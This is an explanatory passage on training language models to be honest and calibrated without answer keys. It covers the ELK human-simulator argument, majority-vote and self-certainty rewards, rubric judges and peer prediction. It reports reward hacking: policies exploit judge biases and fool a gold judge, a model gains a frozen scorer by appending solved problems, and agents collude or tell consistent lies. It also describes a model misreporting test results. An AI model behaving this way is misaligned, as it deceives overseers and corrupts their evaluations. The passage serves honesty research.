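A developer without the resources to check every answer may still be able to check a few. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) analyses a supervisor with a fixed budget for checking each answer, who can't tell an invented citation from a real one if the check exceeds that budget. But the paper's argument concerns checks on a model already in use. During training, a developer could check a random 5% of answers and apply a proper scoring rule to those alone. The expected reward would be 5% of the full score, so the model would still do best by stating the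 true probability that its answer is correct, provided it couldn't predict which answers would be checked, though it would learn more slowly.

Random checks don't help if nobody can judge the answer, however much effort they put in. It can still make sense to give such an answer a probability. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars, for which an honest confidence would be about 50%.

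A model's reports about what it did are often easier to check than its reports about why, because actions leave records. Under one criterion in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model counts as believing a statement if its context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result. If a model reads that three tests failed and then reports that all of them passed, the log is enough to show that it knowingly said something false. No such log exists for a model's reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein worry that a model recommending job candidates could rely on race or gender while giving other justifications. The model might also be sincerely mistaken about its reasons.

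For a contested value judgement, such as whether a tax is fair, a developer could ask what share of people would call it fair. The answer can be used to score a model's confidence, but this is a different question from whether the tax is fair. Some disputed claims are not value judgements. String theory, for example, may be right or wrong even though no grader can yet tell which.

### Hard cases

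If a model believes that an unsafe bridge is safe and says so, its statement is honest but false. If it believes that a safe bridge is unsafe but says it is safe, it is lying, even though the statement is true. A reward based on an answer key penalises the honest mistake and rewards the lie.

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) handles both by treating the speaker's honesty and the statement's truth as separate properties. Tests of lie detectors can easily leave out lies that happen to be true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, but discards questions where that belief is false. Every lie in the test is therefore also false, so a detector that recognised only falsehood could pass.

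A model may also have no belief either way, as when it invents a plausible citation. The traditional definition of lying doesn't cover this case, because it requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. *AI Deception* (2023) also cites a broader definition that does cover it, where lying is asserting what one does not believe. MASK would record no belief and no lie. The case is simpler if the model is asked for its confidence. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is honest if the model states 5%, and dishonest if it presents the guess as fact.

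The hardest case is a model that says whatever it predicts its grader will believe. When the grader is right and the model knows it, each answer matches the model's own belief and looks honest. Its answers differ from an honest model's only when the grader is wrong, so honesty has to be a property of how a model answers across situations.

### The argument from *Eliciting latent knowledge*

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether training could distinguish such a model from an honest one. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose plans by how good the predicted video looks. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To catch these plans, the developers train a reporter, an extra output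 that uses the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Training could produce a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Or it could produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The predictor knows about the tampering, because it needs that knowledge to predict the video.
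2. The reward for an answer depends on human judgement, and people can judge only from what they see and understand.
3. Where people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. Where people are mistaken, the simulator earns more.
4. Nothing else in training reliably favours the translator.
5. Training may therefore produce the simulator, which will report that the diamond is safe whenever a plan would fool a person.

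With the example grader, a reporter that always tells the truth earns 0.8 on average on yes-or-no questions. If the grader's errors are predictable, a simulator can also earn the reward on questions where the grader rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. Up to 10% of questions can be of this kind, so the simulator could average as much as 0.9.

#### Does the model know anything?

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' objection that a language model knows nothing because all it does is predict text. They reply that the objection confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth about many things. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, and restrict the argument to clear cases, in which the question concerns something concrete, the model understands the words, and some feature of its computation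 tracks the fact and improves its predictions by doing so.

This is a good reply for the diamond, but it doesn't cover contested value judgements, where there may be nothing to know. Smith and colleagues also note that a chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack without any internal feature that represents it. If a model's knowledge were spread out like this, a translator might be very hard to learn.

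#### Could better graders see the truth?

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Christiano and colleagues answer that a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would pass this training but still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants help people understand more, but the predictor may still learn things that would take far more computing power to discover and explain.

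These counterexamples show only that a method could fail, because the report's goal is a method that works even in the worst case. In practice, each improvement reduces the number of facts that graders miss. Random checks would also penalise the simulator whenever a check corrected the grader. But *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that rewarding true answers in training can produce a model that is dishonest outside training.

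#### Could the reward tell the reporters apart?

A person could compare answers across similar scenarios. If tampering is visible in one video but hidden in an almost identical one, a simulator will report it only in the first. Christiano and colleagues suspect a reporter could learn to look consistent too, but they call their argument "very far from watertight".

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews contest proposals, including rewards for reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn these rewards by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

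#### Might training favour honesty anyway?

The translator may be simpler than the simulator, because it looks up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to model how a person reasons. Christiano and colleagues respond that simulating a person takes the same amount of work as the predictor grows, while translation may become more and more complicated. They are more hopeful about limiting the reporter's computation, which could favour a reporter that reuses the predictor's work, but they found no version that is sure to succeed.

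In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) offer a later reply, which is to describe the evaluator in each training prompt and then name an ideal evaluator when using the model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions. The reward for agreeing with wrong answers varied, and a label stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, a level absent from training, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine runs failed to improve.

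This is weak evidence about hidden knowledge. The reward formula used the true sums, and for half the range of labels it already gave a higher reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. The model therefore had to extend a pattern from its training. On a question beyond human ability, naming an ideal evaluator might only make the model simulate a better-informed person.

#### What a reward for honesty needs

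A reward based only on whether the grader believes an answer can't favour a translator over a good simulator. The model might still become honest because of how training generalises, but the reward wouldn't ensure it. To favour honesty, a reward must use something besides the grader's opinion of the answer. Candidates include random checks, the model's internal activations, the coherence of its answers and other agents' reports. A developer can also reward a self-report separately from the work it describes, but whoever judges the self-report needs some evidence about that work.

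Additional information is necessary for such a reward but not sufficient, as the proposal to reward variable answers shows.

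## Replacing the answer key with a model's own votes or a rubric

When there is no answer key, a developer can base the reward on which answer the model gives most often, how confident it is, or how well its answers fit together. For open-ended tasks, the developer can instead list what a good answer should contain and have a judge model check each item. These rewards can raise accuracy, sometimes almost as much as true labels do. But a developer can't tell from a model's own answers which of its settled beliefs are false, so training on those answers tends to make the model more confident in whatever it already favoured.

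### Majority votes as the answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the model's most frequent answer to a question as the key. An answer that matches it earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and GRPO continues as usual. Take the dice question again, where the right answer is 1/3, and suppose the eight answers are

1/4, 1/4, 1/3, 1/6, 2/9, 5/12, 11/36, 1/2

1/4 wins the vote, so the key is wrong. Yet five of the eight rewards are correct, because the last five answers are wrong and earn 0. Only the two 1/4 answers and the 1/3 answer get the wrong reward. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong key a "lucky hit".

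They measured how often this happens with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, using 64 answers per problem for each vote. Early in training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is correct, every reward is too, so these figures imply that about 87% of rewards were correct even where the majority was wrong. The model's answers were very scattered, and the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of the total.

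The 92% is weak evidence that voting grades well, because the untrained model solved only 12.9% of these problems. A grader that rejected every answer would give the right reward about 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. Youden's index, J, is more informative. In the example, the vote rejects the only right answer and accepts two of the seven wrong ones, so J is 1 − 2/7 − 1 = −0.29. GRPO then gives each answer of 1/4 an advantage of +1.73 and the right answer −0.58. Voting is a perfect grader on some questions and worse than random on others.

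Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why the second group doesn't ruin training. All questions share the same weights, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong keys therefore matter only if the errors on different questions push the weights in a common direction. In the five models they examined, the errors did not, and the average update from votes matched the update from true labels to within measurement error. Training on true labels still gave better final results, so small differences may add up over a run.

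Lucky hits also depend on wrong answers differing from one another. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. Many questions about a model's honesty are yes-or-no questions, such as whether it ran the tests, so reward accuracy on competition maths is little evidence of reward accuracy on these questions.

### How much of the gain is new ability

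Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, then tested it on the same questions. The table shows average accuracy per attempt before and after training. AMC is an easier maths competition, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
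| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the learning curve for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to that of a model trained on the true answers. The trained models were also more accurate than voting had been before training, which is possible because the votes improve as the model does. The small gains on GPQA fit the point about scatter, since wrong answers there can spread across only three options.

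The largest gains come from the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose original training data probably included AIME 2024 and MATH-500 problems. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems with answers 73% shorter, probably because it had learned to finish its answers in a usable form.

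*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence that the gains don't all come from correct labels. He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only 32 problems, chosen because the model's majority answer to them was nearly always wrong. After about 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The labels can't have taught the model correct answers, so training must have strengthened something more general, such as how it works through problems or formats its answers.

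### Sharpening and collapse

He and colleagues show that voting concentrates probability on the answer that the model already favours, which they call sharpening. Let s be the majority answer's share of the model's answers, and β the strength of the KL penalty. If one round of training were carried to its optimum, the new share would be

s × e^(1/β) / (s × e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

This adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, three updates in a row raise a share of 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. A real update is smaller but goes in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, the majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to about 99% in 50 steps.

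*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that voting over more samples removes random variation exponentially fast but can't detect a systematic mistake. If a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Such mistakes are more common on harder problems, where training would be most useful. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3-4B on each of 29,434 problems. When at least half of the answers agreed, the majority answer was right 87% of the time. Of the harder problems, where no answer had more than three quarters of the votes, 28% had no usable majority, and the majority answer was right on only 69% of the rest.

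Sharpening can also cause losses that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to each question are all the same. Full sharpening changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second question. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied such losses in three models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

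Longer training on more data gives worse results. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. Training on votes matched or beat training on true labels at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward from votes kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Sharpening should cause part of such a fall, because lucky hits disappear as the answers converge. If all eight answers to the dice question were 1/4, every reward would be wrong and every advantage would be zero.

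But the sharpening theorem can't explain a total collapse. It assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, so accuracy on the training questions would settle at the share of questions whose majority answer was right at the start. That share is often higher than the untrained model's accuracy. Accuracy can fall below it only if some majority answers change from right to wrong. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every question, and any change that makes its answers agree more raises the reward. A model that answered "1" to every question would earn the maximum.

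He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Using more answers per question made the vote more reliable but also made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer completed one full pass through the dataset. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, and they found that it moved the model less from its starting point. Voting therefore suits brief training on a small set of questions better than large-scale training.

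They also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse when trained on their own votes gained more from later training on true labels. Time to collapse can therefore be used to compare models. Measuring it needed no labels and took less than a fifth of the tokens of a full comparison.

### Effects on calibration

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers and see how many agree. Sharpening makes this estimate overconfident. Suppose 60% of the majority answers are right. After full sharpening, the model gives the majority answer to each question nearly every time, so its apparent confidence is close to 100% and its ECE is about 0.40.

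A calibration reward such as RLCR doesn't help if it relies on the same votes. Once all the answers agree, they all count as correct, so the model would learn to state full confidence whether it is right or wrong.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding whole answers as right or wrong causes overconfidence even with true labels, so the problem isn't unique to voting. But training on true labels at least concentrates probability on right answers.

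Milder self-training can leave a model's knowledge largely intact. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own outputs. Over five rounds, accuracy and AUROC barely changed (57.3% to 56.7% and 0.711 to 0.704), so the model's confidence still separated its stronger answers from its weaker ones, but its confidence in all of them rose. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that makes all of the model's probabilities more or less extreme, can undo much of this rise. In one variant, a temperature chosen without labels reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.091 achieved with labels. The experiment didn't use majority-vote reinforcement learning, and the repair works only while some ranking survives, because no temperature can separate right answers from wrong ones once every answer has a confidence near 100%.

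### Rewarding the model's own certainty

A reward can also come from the probabilities that the model gives to each next token, without any vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

Here π is the model's distribution over the next token, U assigns every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0, 90% and 10% score 0.51, and 99% and 1% score 1.61. The score is the same whichever token is correct.

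They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with each kind of reward. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority votes | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty did nearly as well on maths and better on code, which the training data didn't include. Zhao and colleagues credit longer, more structured reasoning. Better instruction-following is probably part of the reason, since a smaller model that had produced repetitive text and scored 0% on LiveCodeBench reached 9.9% after training.

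The policy can learn to exploit a fixed scorer. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the policy learned by about step 100 to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Computing the score with the current policy prevented this in their run. But Gupta and Joshi note that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

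Other certainty rewards fail in ways that follow from their formulas. He et al. found that rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) proposes an entropy reward and reports gains on maths and science questions, but acknowledges that the method could "fail catastrophically" if the model is overconfident.

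### Labels and probabilities that fit together

Voting compares answers to a single question. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), compares labels across many questions. It starts with a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

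α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the other labelled claims)) − (number of contradictions)

The language model supplies the probabilities, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second rules out some trivial solutions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct.

The search begins with a few random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score rises, and early on it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The developer can then train on the finished labels.

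Wen and colleagues found that these labels worked about as well for training as true ones on tasks that included checking maths solutions and judging common misconceptions. They also built a task that the method could not solve, where the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the model singled out that preference. The opposite risk is that several concepts, such as "true" and "what most people would call true", produce labels that predict one another. Coherence alone doesn't determine which concept the search will find, so the choice between a translator and a human simulator arises here too.

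#### Logical checks on probabilities

Stated probabilities have to obey some rules whatever the facts are. A claim and its negation must sum to 1, two mutually exclusive claims can't sum to more than 1, and "A and B" can't be more probable than A. A developer can penalise violations without knowing any answers, for example by subtracting

(c(A) + c(not A) − 1)²

from the reward. Models do break these rules, as the RLCR model did on some unfamiliar datasets.

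Repairing such a violation always improves the total Brier score, an old result associated with the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, and the developer lowers both by 0.1. The total Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the claim is true, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is false. This 0.02 improvement is the same either way, so the correction needs no ground truth.

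The gain is also small, because coherence excludes so little. A model that gives 50% to every claim and its negation satisfies the first rule and says nothing useful. A model can also be coherent and badly wrong. Suppose it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and states these probabilities:

- Sydney is the capital: 95%
- Sydney is not the capital: 5%
- Canberra is the capital: 3%
- The national parliament meets in Sydney: 94%

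These probabilities break no rule, but all of them are badly wrong. If the model corrected only its belief about Canberra, raising it to 97%, its probabilities for the two cities would sum to 192% and the penalty would rise. A coherence reward can therefore discourage a model from correcting one belief at a time. Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because every logically possible world satisfies all of them. For example, ten independent claims have 1,024 coherent combinations of true and false, and only one matches the facts.

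### Rubrics

Many tasks have no single answer to vote on. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, each worth a set number of points, and a judge model decides which ones the response meets. The reward is the share of points earned. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for not naming a drug dose, and 2 for asking about current medicines. A response that meets only the first two criteria earns a reward of 0.8.

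This reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by giving 2 points for a question about medicines that the response never asks. A better judge fixes this problem. The reward can also be wrong because the rubric omits something important. If no criterion covers false statements, a response that meets all three criteria but invents a drug interaction earns full marks even from a perfect judge.

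Gupta and Joshi review the evidence on both votes and rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger models. On medical rubrics, the weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. On science rubrics, it credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and rejected 4.4% of met ones. These rates give a J of about 0.83 for medicine and 0.76 for science, both better than the example grader's 0.7. But the errors weren't random. As a policy trained against the weak medical judge, the share of its newly credited criteria that it hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. Training against a strong judge showed no such trend.

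Even with the strong judge, the rubric was inadequate. Model judges that compared responses without a rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. These judges may have had their own biases, but a preference that large suggests that the rubric left out much of what makes a response good. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics worked better when they were written with a reference answer. Policies trained with those rubrics scored 35.9 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without one.

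Zhou and colleagues tested deliberately flawed rubrics. Reversing the criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some lowered them much less. Gupta and Joshi compare the reversed rubric to a grader with negative J and the incomplete one to a grader with a lower but positive J. The second comparison understates the problem with incomplete rubrics. The same criterion is missing every time, so a policy can learn to neglect whatever it covered, which it couldn't do with random errors.

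It is hard to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find. In one experiment, policies exploited six of the eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six affected runs, so inspecting the outputs can help even when the reward looks normal. Stronger judges can make the problem harder to detect. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, and the policies learned to write responses that also fooled the "gold" judge meant to measure their true quality.

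### Adding a little outside checking

Several methods keep the votes but check them against something outside the model. These methods can need few checks, because one check of the majority answer covers a whole group.

JURY-RL, which Gupta and Joshi describe, translates the majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. Across three models and nine benchmarks, it matched training on true answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 in one case. A proof supports the answer only if the translation is accurate, and about 15% of the answers the pipeline accepted were wrong. The check was still good enough for training, probably because its errors had little to do with the model's own. The method works only on questions that can be stated in a formal language.

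A developer can also buy true labels for some of the problems. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that labeling 20% of problems prevented collapse when their method chose which ones to label, but random selection did not. This makes sense, since a true label changes nothing on a problem where the majority vote is already right.

A weak check can still improve on plain voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check each answer and gives extra weight to the votes that pass. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right, yet weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, up from 15.8% with plain voting. On MATH-500, the benefit was largest for the hardest problems.

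Suppose, for example, that two of eight answers are right, three share one wrong answer, and the other three are each wrong in a different way. The tool approves both right answers, one of the three matching wrong ones, and all three of the others, so only a third of its approvals are correct. If an approved vote counts three times, the right answer gets 6 votes, the shared wrong answer 5, and the others 3 each. The right answer wins because the tool's mistakes are spread across different answers. Counting only approved votes is riskier, because the right answer disappears if the tool approves none of its copies. In the study, this kind of strict filtering made the results worse.

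A model can sometimes check its own answers if checking is much easier than answering. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. A small instruction-tuned model that graded its own attempts improved from just above 60% to over 80%. In related runs with base models, reward accuracy dipped as the policy tried to exploit the grader, but then recovered.

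Methods that stabilise voting without an outside check can delay a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi note that such methods can't correct a majority that is systematically wrong. Proofs, tools and purchased labels can correct it, but only for claims that can be checked.

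## Peer prediction: rewarding reports that help predict other reports

Unlike majority voting, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself, peer prediction rewards each of several agents according to how well its report helps predict another agent's, so it needs neither an answer key nor a judge who knows the answer. Economists developed the method for people who review products or grant proposals, and researchers have recently begun training language models with it. Under the right assumptions, an agent does best by being honest if the others are honest. But a group that lies consistently can be rewarded just as much as an honest group, and the method rewards mistakes that all the agents share.

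### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

Suppose an online seller nearly always does a good job. A buyer who has a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to have a good one. If the website pays buyers for agreeing with each other, this buyer earns more on average by reporting a good experience.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this problem in three steps:

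1. Each rater reports what she observed, such as "good" or "bad".
2. A central system converts her report into a forecast of what one other rater, the reference rater, will report.
3. The system scores that forecast against the reference rater's actual report, using a proper scoring rule such as the log score.

With the log score, the payment is

ln P(reference rater's report | my report)

In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Raters have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A rater who has a bad experience should therefore believe the reference rater had a 54% chance of a good one. If the system rewarded agreement, she would report "good". Under the log score, an honest "bad" earns −0.69 on average and a false "good" earns −0.75. The false report scores lower because the system treats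 it as a 71% forecast that the reference rater will report "good", when she believes the chance is only 54%.

Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain by changing her own report while the others stay honest. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The raters and the system share the same prior beliefs about quality and about how often each quality leads to each experience.
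- Different experiences lead to different forecasts of the reference rater's report.
- Raters want to maximise their average payment.
- A rater has no other private information that would help to predict the reference rater's report.

The last assumption fails if, for example, an economist on a grant panel knows what the computer scientists tend to like. She may then report what she expects them to say instead of her own opinion. Miller and colleagues compare her to a "yes-man" who tells the boss what the boss already thinks. The human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* behaves similarly. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for each relevant opinion separately, so that she can report both her own view and the view she expects from the computer scientists. If raters have different prior beliefs, the system can collect those too, preferably before the raters see the product.

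### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) also assumes that people share a prior, but the system doesn't need to know it. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer k then earns

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, y_j is this person's prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight.

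The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of diners call a restaurant bad and 70% call it good, while the average predictions were 20% and 80%. Answering "bad" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and answering "good" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, even though most diners answered "good". The second part is a log score for the predictions, which is highest when they match the actual shares.

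Honesty is an equilibrium because people's own opinions are evidence of how common those opinions are. A diner who had a bad meal expects bad meals to be more common than a diner who had a good one does. She therefore expects the average prediction for "bad" to be too low, which would make "bad" surprisingly common. The argument also assumes that there are many respondents, so that one answer barely changes the shares, and that people with the same opinion have the same beliefs about everyone else.

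Frank and colleagues (2017), cited in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), found that Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest. But people may struggle to see why such a formula rewards honesty. Lehmann (2024), reviewing such methods, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Why a consistent lie earns as much as the truth

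Suppose two agents observe a yes-or-no fact. Each sees it correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If both are honest, their reports match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Pay each agent the log of how much its report raises the probability of the other's:

ln [P(other's report | my report) / P(other's report)]

A match earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 and a mismatch earns ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446.

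| My behaviour | The other agent | Chance of a match | My average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% | 0.066 |
| Random | Honest | 50% | −0.069 |
| Always lies | Honest | 32% | −0.205 |
| Always lies | Always lies | 68% | 0.066 |
| Always says "yes" | Always says "yes" | 100% | 0.307 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent earns the most by being honest too. It earns 0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135 more by looking at the fact than by guessing. If looking takes effort, the system can scale up all the rewards until this difference outweighs the effort. Miller and colleagues show that the same approach can outweigh a bribe.

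But when both agents lie, each also earns 0.066, because swapping "yes" and "no" in both reports doesn't change which reports match. More generally, an honest agent's average payment equals the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much knowing one report helps predict the other. Any one-to-one relabelling of the answers leaves the mutual information unchanged. So no number of reports is enough to determine whether the agents are telling the truth or consistently using the wrong labels.

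Breaking the tie requires outside information. If a developer knows that 90% of the true answers are "yes", they can tell that a group answering "no" 90% of the time is lying. A few questions with known answers would also expose a group that lies about everything, but not a group that lies only on questions whose answers the developer couldn't know.

Language models start out using words with their ordinary meanings, so they are unlikely to swap "yes" and "no". They are more likely to drift towards answering a related question that is easier to agree on, such as whether a typical reader would believe the claim.

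### Uninformative agreement, collusion and shared errors

In the table, agents that always say "yes" earn more than four times as much as honest ones. The payments still use the probabilities for honest reports, under which a match is good evidence that both agents looked. Raters also earn more by always reporting "good" in the example from Miller and colleagues. If all of them do so, each earns −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest raters.

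One way to avoid overpaying empty agreement is to recalculate the probabilities from the reports that agents actually make. If everyone says "yes", the payment becomes ln(1/1) = 0. But recalculating also removes the penalty that fixed probabilities impose on a lone agent that always lies. The new probabilities account for this agent's "yes" meaning "no", so it earns 0.066 like everyone else.

Multi-task peer prediction, a later family of methods, compares answers across questions. In a simple version, two agents each earn 1 point if their answers to the same question agree and lose 1 point if their answers to two unrelated questions agree. Honest agents earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 on average, agents that always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0, and a lone liar earns −0.18. Two consistent liars still earn 0.18, so the relabelling limit still applies.

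Agents can also collude. Miller and colleagues offer three replies:

- The system can fund each rater's payment from another rater's, so that the payments sum to zero and the group as a whole can't gain.
- It can choose the reference raters at random after the reports are in, which makes private deals harder to arrange.
- It can look for suspicious patterns and ask an outside expert to examine some of the products.

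Random matching and zero-sum payments are less useful against agents that have all adopted the same convention, as copies of one model might. Random matching makes no difference if every possible partner follows the convention. Zero-sum payments remove the group's profit, but a single agent that returns to honest reporting still loses. Only the outside expert adds new information.

Agents can make the same errors without coordinating. Suppose two agents copy their answers from the same reference book, which is wrong 20% of the time. Each is still right 80% of the time, but now they always match. With the probabilities recalculated for this case, each earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.693, about ten times what each would earn if they were equally accurate but investigated independently. An agent that corrects a mistake in the book loses money, because its report no longer matches the other agent's.

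The usual reply is to use a large and varied group of agents, which helps if their errors differ. But agents from different companies may still share errors if they learned from much the same text.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply these ideas to language models. Several participant models answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, tries to predict their answers. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. Scoring one participant, the source, against another, the target, works as follows:

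1. The expert reads the question, plus three earlier questions with the target's answers to them. The developer records the log-probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer to the new question.
2. The expert does the same again, but this time it also sees the source's answers to all four questions.
3. The source earns the increase in log-probability.
4. The roles rotate until every participant has been the source for every target and every expert.

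The total score for source s, where A is an answer, t a target and j an expert, is

Σ_t Σ_j [ln P_j(A_t | A_s) − ln P_j(A_t)]

The expert only has to use one answer to predict another, without deciding which is right. The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning.

Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed sources should earn more even when the targets are wrong. A student who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes classmates will make, whereas a classmate's wrong answer reveals little about the right one. This partly addresses the problem of shared errors, but only if the expert can infer the likely mistake from a correct answer, which a very small model may struggle to do.

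#### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts know the same joint probability distribution over the participants' honest answers. Participants can report their honest answer or transform it by a fixed rule. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

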